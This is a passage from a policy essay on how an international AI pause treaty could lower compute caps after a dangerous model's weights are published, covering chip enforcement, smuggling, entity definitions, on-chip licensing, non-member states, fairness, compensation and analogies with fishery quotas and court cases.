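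A treaty could reverse this, so that an emergency cut stayed in force unless both countries voted to end it. The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule since 1995. Its members adopt the ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot block it alone. But the United States later obstructed the system by refusing to agree to new members of the WTO's appeals body. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals. Under the MIRI agreement, either country could do much the same by refusing to agree on a Director-General, so the treaty would have to name a deputy who could act while the post was empty.

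A rule that lets one country keep a cut in place could also invite abuse. The lower cap would apply to both countries, but it would hurt the one with the larger companies more. The other country might refuse to end the cut long after the danger had turned out to be smaller than expected. If neither country trusted the other to vote honestly, they would probably reject the rule during the negotiations. The rule could partly prevent this by letting independent testers end the cut without a vote if they found that the released model was below the permitted threshold. That would correct false alarms, but it wouldn't help when the model was above the threshold and the countries disagreed about how large the cut should be.

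A third option would let either country extend the emergency cut once, for perhaps 90 days, and require both votes for anything longer. In the example above, the violator would then finish on day 181 instead of day 100. That is still far short of two years, but the governments would have four months to negotiate instead of one. Thirty days may be enough for a second round of tests, but it seems short for Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement. When they announced their AI dialogue in September 2026, they gave themselves until November to hold the next meeting. A standing council could presumably meet sooner, though its members would still need instructions from their governments.

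An expiry date suits an emergency that passes, such as a flood, but published weights remain available, so the original reason for a cut may never disappear. It would therefore make sense for the first, provisional cut to expire on a fixed date, and for a cut confirmed by the council to last until somebody shows that it is no longer needed. New tests might show that the model helps violators less than officials feared, or countries might develop defences against the attacks it makes possible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives better protective measures as one reason to raise or remove a threshold.

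Somebody would have to look for such evidence regularly, because organisations would want their lost chips back but officials might prefer to leave a cautious limit alone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a survey in which American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. Scher and colleagues plan a conference to review the whole agreement every three years and accept that this may be too long for AI. For a cap that has just fallen by half or more, a yearly review would be more reasonable, with a duty to publish the evidence for keeping the cap. Organisations would at least know when they could next argue for the return of their chips.

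## Making a lower cap take effect

In the example of the violator with 16 chips, the violator's capacity fell on the day the Director-General signed the order. In practice, an organisation would first have to work out which chips it held, decide which to give up, and then switch those off or hand them over. Inspectors would then have to check that it had done so.

A delay in enforcing the lower cap could leave enough time to finish a forbidden model. Suppose a company has 16,000 H100s in monitored facilities, the most the cap allows, when a release brings the cap down to 1,600. In the worst case, the company immediately puts all its chips to work on a forbidden model and nobody stops it. If it had a thousand times as much work left as the violator with 16 chips, it would also finish in 73 days. With 1,600 chips, the same work would take two years.

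One day at full speed does the work of ten days at the lower speed, so every day of delay in switching off the surplus shortens the breakout time by nine days. The company finishes on day 604 if the surplus is switched off after 14 days, on day 460 if it is switched off after 30, and on day 190 if it is switched off after 60. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for bringing chips under control when their agreement begins. With that long to comply, the company would finish 47 days before the deadline.

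### From the order to the inspection

A later cut should take much less time than the initial 120 days, because much of that period is for finding chips. Under Article V, each state must locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and enter it in a register. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one consolidates chips in monitored facilities. Owners keep their chips, and a large data centre can stay where it is. A small cluster may have to move into a bigger facility, where its owner would use it remotely.

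The register gives the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. States need to update it only every 90 days, so it could be almost three months out of date when an order arrives. It also doesn't record who owns or rents the chips, because the agreement counts clusters. A per-entity cap would need that information before the release, since tracing ownership during the emergency could take weeks.

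The company would want to give up its least useful chips. Article V counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, which stops an owner from writing off chips and secretly repairing them. But the same rule might let a company with 800 broken chips count them towards the 14,400 it had to surrender. The company would also have a reason to keep the chips with the most memory, because 1,600 H200s would count as the same capacity as 1,600 H100s but have 76% more memory for running the released model. The authority could require the company to give up the same proportion of its working chips of each type.

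Closing whole buildings would be easier to check than removing nine racks out of every ten. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut a facility's power from a single point. By their figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so the company's consumption should fall from roughly 16 megawatts to 1.6. Inspectors could confirm the drop at the electricity supply within hours.

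Article VII already requires operators to power down their chips if the technical body can't be sure the chips are being used only for permitted work. Inspectors or approved devices must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. The technical body may also limit how fast chips run. These powers exist to prevent prohibited uses, so a treaty would have to extend them to enforcing a cap.

However, the owner can easily switch the chips back on. If the company expels the inspectors and restarts the 14,400 idle chips, its breakout time returns to 73 days plus the restart time. Switching chips off therefore does little against an open breach, which is where a lower cap was supposed to help most. The Iran deal took a similar risk by leaving surplus centrifuges in monitored storage at Natanz, but Iran would have had to reinstall those, whereas chips left in their racks only need power.

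Ruling out a quick restart would require moving the chips out of the owner's reach or destroying them. Selling them to other companies in the same country would not be enough if the government might take over all of those companies. Sending them abroad would be safer, although some could be stolen on the way. A hundred chips missing from a shipment of 14,400 would be less than 1%, but they could do 10^23 FLOP in 12 days. Article V lets inspectors observe transfers and lets the technical body demand records of who has held the chips.

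Destroying the chips is the most secure option. Officials would supervise the work, use approved methods and issue a certificate, and nobody could salvage or resell components without permission. But destruction is too drastic for an emergency order that might lapse after thirty days or prove to be based on a false alarm. A reasonable sequence would be to switch chips off within days, move them to storage outside the owner's control within weeks, and destroy them only once the council had confirmed a lasting cut.

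Inspectors could check the chips at declared facilities against the serial numbers in the register. If they suspected that the company had chips elsewhere, the council could request a challenge inspection under Article X, which requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the request. But the council can make that request only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

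They would also have to check what the remaining 1,600 chips were doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that training would hardly slow down without three measures that still need work: reliably accounting for a chip's activity and memory, wiping that memory frequently, and accurately recalculating the chip's outputs. The author thinks these measures would probably slow training with current algorithms, but sees no fundamental reason why they would slow research if powerful AI could quickly invent new algorithms. That is an argument for reducing the number of chips as well, since an idle chip can't help with any research.

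### Smaller clusters are harder to find

The discussion so far applies when inspectors know about nearly all the chips. Hidden chips are harder to find when fewer of them are in one place. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters of each size are to find, and their timetable for registering clusters when the agreement begins. The signs of cooling in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

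| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Large industrial plant | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days | Day 100 |
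| 16 | Challenging | None that stands out | 2 years | Year 2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Power consumption is little help in finding data centres below that size, since a cluster of 100 H100s uses about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Authorities would have to rely more on sales records, interviews, informants and sting operations.

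The registration timetable roughly follows how long a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the agreement's training threshold. The timetable conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips. If a release left only 10^23 FLOP of training to do, each cluster would need a tenth of the time. A cluster of 100 chips could then finish on day 12, although nobody would have to register it until day 100.

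Lowering the unmonitored-cluster limit would be particularly hard. If it fell from 16 H100s to 1.6, the rule would cover owners of two to 16 H100s for the first time. The authority would have no list of these owners, so the order would depend largely on them coming forward. The timetable of Scher and colleagues gives "never" as the date for registering single H100s.

Lowering a per-entity cap from 16,000 H100s to 1,600 would avoid this difficulty, because the surplus chips would already be in the register. But the release would also make smaller hidden clusters dangerous. Before it, a secret project would have needed about 16,000 H100s to finish within two years, which satellites would have had a good chance of finding. Afterwards it would need only 1,600, which could share a cooling system like a hospital's. The authority would therefore have to search harder for hidden chips while it enforced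 the lower cap.

### Missing and smuggled chips

Epoch AI has the most comprehensive public figures on who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, by Epoch's count, there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and Epoch has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

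Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities, although it looked only for large facilities whose details it could confirm from public sources. Governments could require companies to declare where the rest are. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the chips that have no known owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They use that number as an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the same chips could instead form more than 600 clusters of 1,600.

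Some chips have disappeared from the records through smuggling. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The estimate is more than a year old and its range is very wide. Some of these chips may also be among the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China, so the two figures can't simply be added. Even 100,000 H100s would fill about 60 clusters of 1,600 chips.

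A cut could make smuggling worse by suddenly creating a large surplus of chips. In 2025 an H100 cost around $31,000. If a cut idled 10 million chips and 1% of them went missing, smugglers would have 100,000 chips worth about $3 billion at that price, though the surplus might well push prices down. Scher and colleagues propose that governments watch chip repair businesses as well as known smuggling networks, and that officials buy broken chips to certify their destruction.

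New chips are easier to control. Article VI would place every AI chip under monitoring from the factory until its installation in a declared facility, and would halt production wherever inspectors could not do this. Few factories are involved, since TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The council could also limit annual production, which would matter after a cut because permitted buyers would need far fewer new chips. If tracking worked perfectly, the number of hidden chips could not grow, and would fall as chips wore out.

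### What counts as one entity

*AI breakout time* applies its cap to "any one entity" without defining the term. Suppose the company with 16,000 chips responds to the order by creating nine subsidiaries, giving each 1,600 chips and keeping the last 1,600 itself. All ten companies are within the cap, but no chip has moved and the same engineers can still use all 16,000. The company could also sell the surplus to nine independent companies and rent it back. Counting only the chips each company legally owns would miss both arrangements.

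Existing laws offer ways to deal with subsidiaries. California's SB 53 imposes its strictest duties on developers with large enough revenue, and it counts the revenue of companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. American sanctions generally extend to a company if sanctioned people together own at least half of it. Either test would treat the ten companies in the example as one, but neither would cover chips rented from an independent company.

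The cap would therefore have to cover chips that an organisation can use as well as those it owns. A cloud provider with 500,000 chips might rent them to thousands of customers, none of whom use more than a few hundred. If all the chips counted against the provider, a cap of 1,600 would close its business even though no customer could come close to training a dangerous model. A better rule might count rented chips against the customer, and count against the provider only the chips that are idle or that it uses itself. The rule would have to limit how many chips a customer could use at any moment, because under a monthly average a customer could rent ten times its allowance for three days in every 30.

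Such a rule would require providers to know who their customers are and which of them are connected. Koopmanschap and Barten find identity checks on cloud customers in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed, and the agreement by Scher and colleagues is not one of them. The American government already accepts that renting chips can matter as much as owning them, since the controls it announced in November 2026 cover chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

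Joint ventures create another gap. If three companies each own a third of a venture with 12,000 chips, a test based on majority ownership assigns the chips to none of them. Dividing the chips equally would assign 4,000 to each, but the partners could take turns using all 12,000. The safest rule would count all 12,000 against every partner entitled to use them, though it would overstate the partners' combined capacity and discourage some harmless projects.

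It is hardest to decide what counts as one entity when a state controls the chips. If every ministry, military command and national laboratory counted separately, a government could hold dozens of times the cap. China would probably object to counting everything a state controls as one entity, because its state-owned companies would have to share a single cap with their government while each private American company had its own.

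Even private companies might not remain independent of their government in a crisis. If a country had 40 of them, each with 1,600 chips, its government could take control of all 64,000 chips and finish the two years' work in about 18 days. A treaty meant to keep governments years away from dangerous AI would need to limit each country's total number of chips as well. That total might be hard to verify, because Article VII allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres.

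If compute is counted by cluster instead of by owner, someone might spread a training run across many sites, each small enough to escape monitoring. A paper listed by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, calls this risk "compute structuring" and warns that decentralised training could be harder to detect and shut down. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes how the institute reviewed research on the subject, simulated training over internet connections, and then added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster that needs monitoring. The definition now includes any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

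MIRI says this closes the loophole. The new definition also partly answers the earlier objection that counting chips by speed ignores how well they can run a released model. It leaves only nine H200s unmonitored, down from 16. Under the earlier assumptions, nine H200s could run about 270 sessions of the hypothetical model at once, close to the 280 that 16 H100s could run.

### Chips that need a licence

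Renewable licences could let an authority lower a cap without moving any hardware. Each chip would have a secure component that checked for a digitally signed licence allowing that chip to run for a fixed time or number of operations. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner loaded a new licence. Offline versions wouldn't need a constant connection to the licensing office. To lower the company's cap from 16,000 chips to 1,600, the authority would renew 1,600 licences and let the others expire.

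The length of the licence would determine how quickly the cut took effect. With thirty-day licences, the surplus chips would all stop within 30 days, and the violator in the example would finish on day 460 at the earliest. With seven-day licences, the earliest finish would be day 667. But with shorter licences, a fault or cyberattack at the licensing office could shut down permitted services within days.

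Licences would also work against an owner who expelled the inspectors, because the chips would stop when their licences ran out. To deter countries from leaving the agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest requiring several countries to approve each renewal, so that the others could withhold approval if one withdrew. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. If both countries had to approve every licence, either could cut the other's computing power by doing nothing. That would prevent one country from letting an emergency cut lapse, but it would also give each country enormous power over the other's economy, and perhaps neither would accept that.

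The technology for enforcing a lower cap through controls on chips is not ready. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten found offline licensing in three of the eight proposals they examined and remote kill-switches in four, but they wrote that methods for controlling monitored chips still needed implementation details and lower costs. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be available within months. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate and still expected the stronger controls to take the full two to five years.

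After that, manufacturers would have to put the controls into new chips, which might take four years by the same estimate, or add them to existing ones. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that existing chips could be modified in one to two years if the authorities were already tracking them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that governments might have more robust on-chip security after two years of work. If serious work began in 2027, widespread and reliable licensing would be unlikely before about 2030, and a pause that started sooner would depend on inspectors and power switches.

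Existing chips could get a weaker form of licensing through a change to their firmware, the basic software built into them. However, owners could refuse to install it, and a government could probably find a way round it. Licences would make it much quicker to lower a cap on registered chips. Neither form of licensing would affect hidden chips that never received the controls, so inspectors would still have to find those.

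### States outside the agreement

A lower cap binds only the states that have accepted it, while people anywhere can download the released weights. MIRI would deal with other states mainly by denying them chips. Article VI presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside. MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

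Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may be unable to join such a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even a successful embargo would take years to work. MIRI expects the stock of useful chips outside the coalition to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. If an outside state already had 16,000 H100s, the release in the example would immediately cut its breakout time to 73 days, and lowering the coalition's own cap would not make that state give up any chips. MIRI also thinks that a rogue state with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. A published model that was good at AI research could shorten that considerably.

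The coalition could act faster against outsiders who rent its chips. The draft agreement still allows these rentals if inspectors can monitor the work, but Scher and colleagues note that members could ban them. After a release, members could apply the lower cap to outsiders as soon as they applied it to their own customers, or stop renting to outsiders altogether.

The other approach is to persuade states to join. MIRI would offer new members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and would help poorer countries with technical work and costs. Members could also ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition. A deep cut to the cap would make joining less attractive, because the coalition would have less computing power to share while companies elsewhere kept all of theirs. MIRI already worries that such companies could undercut competitors inside the coalition,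 and that those competitors would then lobby their governments against taking part. The coalition could reserve some of its remaining capacity for states that joined after a cut.

If persuasion failed, members would start with measures such as trade restrictions, financial sanctions and visa bans. The agreement would then allow them to carry out cyber operations and seize or disable hardware. Sanctions alone might work too late or not at all. North Korea, for example, withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions from most of the world.

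A member might also leave the agreement rather than accept a lower cap. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. A state that complied would give up far more than the cap required. But a state that left to keep its chips would have little reason to comply, and the notice period is five times as long as the 73 days it would need.

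## Who bears the cost, and whether the rule is fair

A company that has to give up chips after a release can object that it kept to the cap, trained nothing forbidden, and is losing hardware because someone else published a model's weights. That person may own no chips and so lose nothing. *AI breakout time* doesn't discuss this. It does leave room for physical force against especially harmful violators and their data centres, but the cap would still fall for everyone.

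Supporters of the rule can reply that the lower cap is a safety measure, not a punishment for the company. Governments set the original cap to keep every holder, even those with a perfect record, years away from building dangerous AI. After the release, less work remained, so the company's own chips could finish it sooner, whoever was to blame. A quarantine follows the same logic when it confines travellers who did nothing wrong.

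This reply is right about the purpose of the cut. Suppose nobody had published anything, and researchers had discovered that a model everyone already had was more capable than they thought. The breakout time would be just as short, and the authority would calculate the same cut, because the calculation doesn't depend on fault. But the reply justifies taking chips only where that lengthens a breakout time that has become too short, and it leaves open who should pay. Similarly, a city may have good reason to demolish a house to stop a fire, and the neighbours whose homes this saved could still share the cost.

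### Two firms

Suppose firm A holds 10,000 chips, the most the cap allows, and firm B holds 1,000. Before the release, A would have needed two years to build a dangerous model, and B, with a tenth of the chips, would have needed 20. The release halves the remaining work. The authority can lower the cap to 5,000 chips or order every holder to give up half its chips.

| | Before the release | After it, with no cut | Ceiling of 5,000 | Everyone loses half |
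|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| B's chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| A's breakout time | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| B's breakout time | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| B's share of all chips | 9% | 9% | 17% | 9% |

Both versions return A to two years. The proportional cut also moves B from 10 years to 20, although the target was two. If the authority only wants to restore the safety margin, it has no reason to take B's chips, and the whole reduction should fall on A.

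That changes somewhat if the firms might pool their chips. A government that took over both firms would finish in about 20 months under the common ceiling and 22 months under the proportional cut. The difference would be larger in an industry with many small holders, since a common ceiling lets them keep all their chips.

### When a leak pays

The common ceiling makes B better off. Suppose customers spend $1.1 billion a year on AI services, split between the firms in proportion to their chips. B's revenue rises from $100 million to $183 million, and A's falls from $1 billion to $917 million. B might gain even more by buying A's surplus chips. Another 4,000 would make it as big as A, and the two firms would then hold 10,000 chips between them, only 9% fewer than before the release.

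B would need a model to leak, and in a working pause nobody should have one above the permitted threshold. B could train one in secret or obtain an old one. *AI breakout time* proposes destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but a single employee who had kept a copy could still publish it. Publication would also give the model to A, which has more chips to run it on.

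If B did have a model to leak, it would compare its gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance that investigators identify it. Over a two-year cut, B gains about $167 million. If investigators identify one leaker in ten, the penalty has to exceed $1.67 billion, nearly 17 times B's original annual revenue. B couldn't pay that, so a fine alone would not deter it, though prison for the people responsible might. If investigators identified half of all leakers, a penalty of about $330 million would be enough. Companies could make identification more likely by making each copy of their weights slightly different, so that investigators could trace a leaked file to its source, but a careful leaker might remove the differences with further training.

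A proportional cut removes B's motive, because B's share of the chips stays at 9%. A levy could also remove it, without taking chips that B can safely keep. In the example, B gains the $83 million a year that A loses, so paying that windfall to A would cancel both changes. The gain equals the loss only because the example keeps total spending fixed. An authority would find a real windfall much harder to measure.

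The authority could also lower the offender's cap first. In 2012, Polish fishermen caught more salmon than their quota allowed, and the European Commission deducted the excess from Poland's later quotas, according to CCB's *Polish Illegal Salmon Fishing* (2013). This would not work against an anonymous uploader, who has no quota to deduct from. If B were the culprit, confiscating all 1,000 of its chips would be a reasonable penalty but would do nothing about A's shorter breakout time.

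A state outside the agreement keeps all its chips under either kind of cut. If it has 10,000 and the members have 100,000, halving the members' chips raises its share of the total from 9% to 17%. The members' courts also have no power over its officials. A state with plenty of hardware would probably rather keep a strong model to itself than give it to its rivals. Publishing the model makes more sense for a state that has few chips and mainly wants other countries to have fewer. The members could threaten sanctions, but they would have to show that the state was responsible, and it could upload the files anonymously.

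### Hoarding and silence

Proportional cuts encourage hoarding. If B expects to lose half its chips and wants 1,000 afterwards, it should buy another 1,000 now, which the old cap of 10,000 allows. If many firms did this, there would be far more chips in the world on the day of the release. The authority could calculate each firm's cut from its holdings on a fixed date in the past, but that would favour firms that were already large.

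Under a common cap, A has no use for extra declared chips. Lowering the cap makes hidden chips more valuable, because legal computing power becomes scarcer.

Companies might also keep thefts secret to avoid the cut. If each chip earns $2 an hour, A loses about $1.7 million for every week that 5,000 of them sit idle, and it avoids that loss for as long as nobody learns of the theft. Fireworks AI took almost five weeks to publicly disclose a theft of weights, even though it didn't face a cut in its chips.

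American aviation regulators have long dealt with a similar reluctance to report. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The rules of a pause could protect a company from penalties if it reported a theft within a few days, and give it priority for any compensation. The company would still have to obey the lower cap, so it would still have some reason to stay silent.

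Sharing the burden may help, since everyone who could lose chips has a reason to care about everyone else's security. Two firms might well check on each other, but with several hundred, each would be tempted to leave the checking to the others.

### What happens when fishers pay for poaching

Fishery regulators often face the same complaint. They set a total legal catch and divide it among licence holders. Where poachers take a lot, the regulators may lower the legal catch to leave enough animals in the water.

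South Africa has for years allowed for poaching when setting the legal catch of west coast rock lobster. By 2021 the stock of legal-sized males was about 1.5% of its 1910 level. When government scientists work out how much legal fishing the stock can bear, they assume that poaching will continue at its recent level. The Consultative Advisory Forum for Marine Living Resources' *Special Project Report on the review of the TAC* explains why that level is hard to establish. Trade records suggested that illegal exports had fallen from about 1,800 tonnes a year to 400 over 12 years, but enforcement data suggested that the total illegal catch had doubled or tripled over most of the same period. The scientists compromised by assuming that poachers sold between 400 and 700 tonnes a year locally.

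The largest cut to South Africa's catch limit for West Coast rock lobster came in 2018. The conservation group WWF persuaded a court to strike down the previous season's limit of 1,924 tonnes as unsustainable, and the government set the next one at 1,084 tonnes. *Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries on West Coast Rock Lobster Total Allowable Catch*, from the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, explains that officials had chosen the higher figure because they assumed illegal fishing would decline. The ministry complained that poachers were "robbing right holders and communities" of income and asked fishers to report them. An authority that set its first chip cap assuming nobody would leak a model might likewise have to make a larger cut later.

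None of the roughly 600 right holders opposed WWF's lawsuit, according to Stop Illegal Fishing (2018), and an organisation representing about 2,000 small-scale fishers supported it while asking for a different division of the catch. Resistance was stronger in 2021, when the government lowered the catch limit from 837 tonnes to 600. The association of commercial right holders disputed the method behind the poaching estimate. Several small-scale groups wanted to keep the old limit and argued that any cuts should fall on large companies, which could make up the loss in other fisheries.

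After these complaints, the minister asked the forum for advice. The forum recommended 700 tonnes for that season, with further cuts to follow, and suggested that the treasury consider paying small-scale fishers. The scientists had warned that in earlier phased reductions the government had made only the first cut. The South African Government announced that the minister had accepted the forum's recommendations. The forum also said that some people who had failed to get permits fished anyway to feed their families, which it said was often called "protest fishing".

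The catch limit eventually rose from 505 tonnes to 800 for the season that began in November 2025, according to *Let them eat kreef!* (Yeld, 2025). The head of the commercial association said that years of sacrifice had brought results, while a trust that supports small-scale fishers complained that commercial firms had gained most. By some estimates, the illegal trade was still at least twice the legal limit.

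Canada went further with its fishery for elvers, or baby eels, which sold for about $5,000 a kilogram in 2023. The government closed the season early in 2020 and 2023 because of unauthorised fishing, and did not open it in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a set of suggested answers for the minister, acknowledges the harm to the 11 licence holders but says that such closures generally bring no compensation.

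A licensed eel fisher told Canada's Parliament how he understood officials to estimate the illegal catch. If he caught one kilogram in a night alongside 50 unlicensed people, he said in testimony published by openparliament.ca, officials would assume the others had caught 50 kilograms and subtract that from the legal limit. If he is right, a licence holder who honestly reports a good night's catch increases the deduction. An authority that used companies' own reports to decide how far to lower their compute caps would create the same problem.

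Eel licence holders have repeatedly gone to court over quotas and closures, according to *Another battle over lucrative juvenile eel fishery lands in court*. Western Wheel's *Transfer of baby eel quota to First Nations was unfair* reports that a federal judge found officials had not consulted two companies enough before cutting their 2023 quotas. That cut moved quota to Indigenous communities and was not a response to poaching, but companies that lost chips could also complain that they were not consulted enough.

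In 2026 Canada raised its catch limit for young eels by 22%, to 12,180 kg, the first change since 2005. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes the increase partly to new rules on possession and export, and to an app that tracks eels from the river to the exporter (*Government of Canada announces management measures for the 2026 elver fishing season*, 2026).

Chip holders would have less to gain from accepting a cut than fishers do. Lobsters left in the sea can breed, so fishers who accept a cut may get their catch back, but Firm A's idle chips would only go out of date while the published weights stayed in circulation. A lower legal limit also doesn't necessarily stop poachers. Illegal and unreported catches of eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna continued unabated after regulators introduced a quota in 1999, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect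 of total allowable catch*.

One detail of the South African method may be worth copying. Steady poaching has little effect on the limit scientists recommend, because a stock that has withstood it must be productive enough to replace the losses, but a change in poaching does alter the recommendation. Governments could similarly allow for some leaks when they set the first chip cap, so that only an unexpectedly powerful release would require a cut.

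### States without a vote

South African fishers could take their complaint to an elected minister, and the South African Government notes that they can appeal against a limit within 30 days. Most countries would have no vote on a chip cap under the US-China council that Scher and colleagues propose. They argue that a small council can adjust the rules faster and reflects which countries matter most to AI development. Other powerful states might join later.

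International law generally binds a state only to treaties it has accepted, so every member would have agreed to this procedure. But that agreement means less if a state joined mainly because it could not buy AI chips otherwise. Such a state might have to switch off a university's chips because of a leak from an American company, with no say in the decision. A common ceiling would avoid most such cases, since small holders would already be below it. A vote like the Montreal Protocol's, which needs majorities of both rich and developing countries, would give the other members a say in any lasting cut.

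### Paying for the chips

In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Whether the government would owe firm A money probably depends on what it did with the firm's chips.

An order to switch them off would look like regulation. American courts usually judge such cases by the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A's loss would be large, but A could hardly claim surprise if the original law had said the cap might fall.

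Moving the chips to government storage would be riskier. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop to support prices was a physical taking. The government had to pay for it, even though a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much. The Court also rejected the argument that growers had accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins, so a clause in A's chip permit might not protect the government.

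If the government destroyed the chips, it could cite two older cases to argue that it owed A no compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order an owner to cut down healthy-looking cedar trees, without paying for the trees, because they carried a fungus that threatened nearby apple orchards. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation to oil companies after the US Army destroyed their depots in Manila so that advancing Japanese troops could not use them. Like A, the owners in both cases had not created the danger. But the army had only hours to act, whereas the government could keep A's chips in storage for months before deciding whether to destroy them.

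Even if A won, it would normally get money rather than its chips back, so a lawsuit need not delay the cut. At 2025 prices, 5,000 new H100s cost about $155 million and 10 million cost about $310 billion, so the cost of compensation might make officials hesitate to order a very large cut. If the government paid the price of new chips for old ones, a firm with ageing hardware might welcome a leak. The government should therefore pay only what the chips were worth just before the release.

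### Appeals and secret evidence

A could challenge two decisions: that the released model exceeds the permitted threshold, and that the danger calls for a 50% cut. A could check the first itself, because the weights are public and an independent laboratory can repeat most of the tests. But the authority would have good reason to keep some test questions secret, especially those about biological weapons. The authority might also rely on intelligence about who already has the model and how many chips they hold.

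Courts have found partial solutions to this problem. The US president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see the classified evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The UN then appointed an ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the list.

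Under a pause, A could get a summary of the evidence, and lawyers with security clearance could examine the rest on its behalf. They would have to work fast, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues an emergency cut would last only 30 days without the council's approval. South African fishers have that long just to lodge an appeal. The chips could stay off during the appeal, as long as the authority didn't destroy them before it was over.

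### Homes and universities

Most of these difficulties concern companies, which already accept inspections in many industries. Homes are different in this respect, and better training methods could eventually bring the limit down to the level of home computers. A large release could do so suddenly.

Investigators might try to find hidden chips by the heat they give off. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had conducted a search, and needed a warrant, when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect lamps used for growing cannabis. The authority would therefore need reason to suspect particular households, or a court willing to approve searches of whole neighbourhoods. Either kind of search would be hard to justify if many people might own the same computer for playing games.

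At a university, hundreds of people may share one cluster, and a per-entity cap would treat them as a single holder. If 200 researchers shared 400 chips and the cap fell to 100, each would have half a chip on average, while a start-up with five employees could keep 20 chips per person. Checks on chip use might also expose medical records or unpublished research. Scher and colleagues would also have governments interview AI researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the forbidden research. If so, the number of interviews would be manageable, but the same few people would live under permanent suspicion.

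### Open models and concentrated power

Defenders of open models worry more about who would control the chips after a cut than about the cut itself. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build and run them. A statement that Mozilla organised the same year, signed by researchers including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, argued that public access and scrutiny make AI safer. Outsiders can study an open model, find its faults and build on it without asking a company's permission.

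An authority that can switch off a company's surplus chips when the cap falls could also switch off those of a newspaper or an opposition party. Researchers need hardware to study a released model and develop defences against it, so a deep cut might hinder them when their work was most urgent. If users might later push a permitted open model over the threshold, the rule could also give every company with chips to lose a reason to lobby for a ban on publishing any model weights.

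On the other hand, a common ceiling restricts the largest companies most. In the two-firm example, it reduces A's advantage over B from ten to one to five to one. Someone worried about concentrated power might therefore prefer it to a system that lets a few licensed laboratories do what others can't. But that reasoning holds only if governments and their favoured companies obey the ceiling too.

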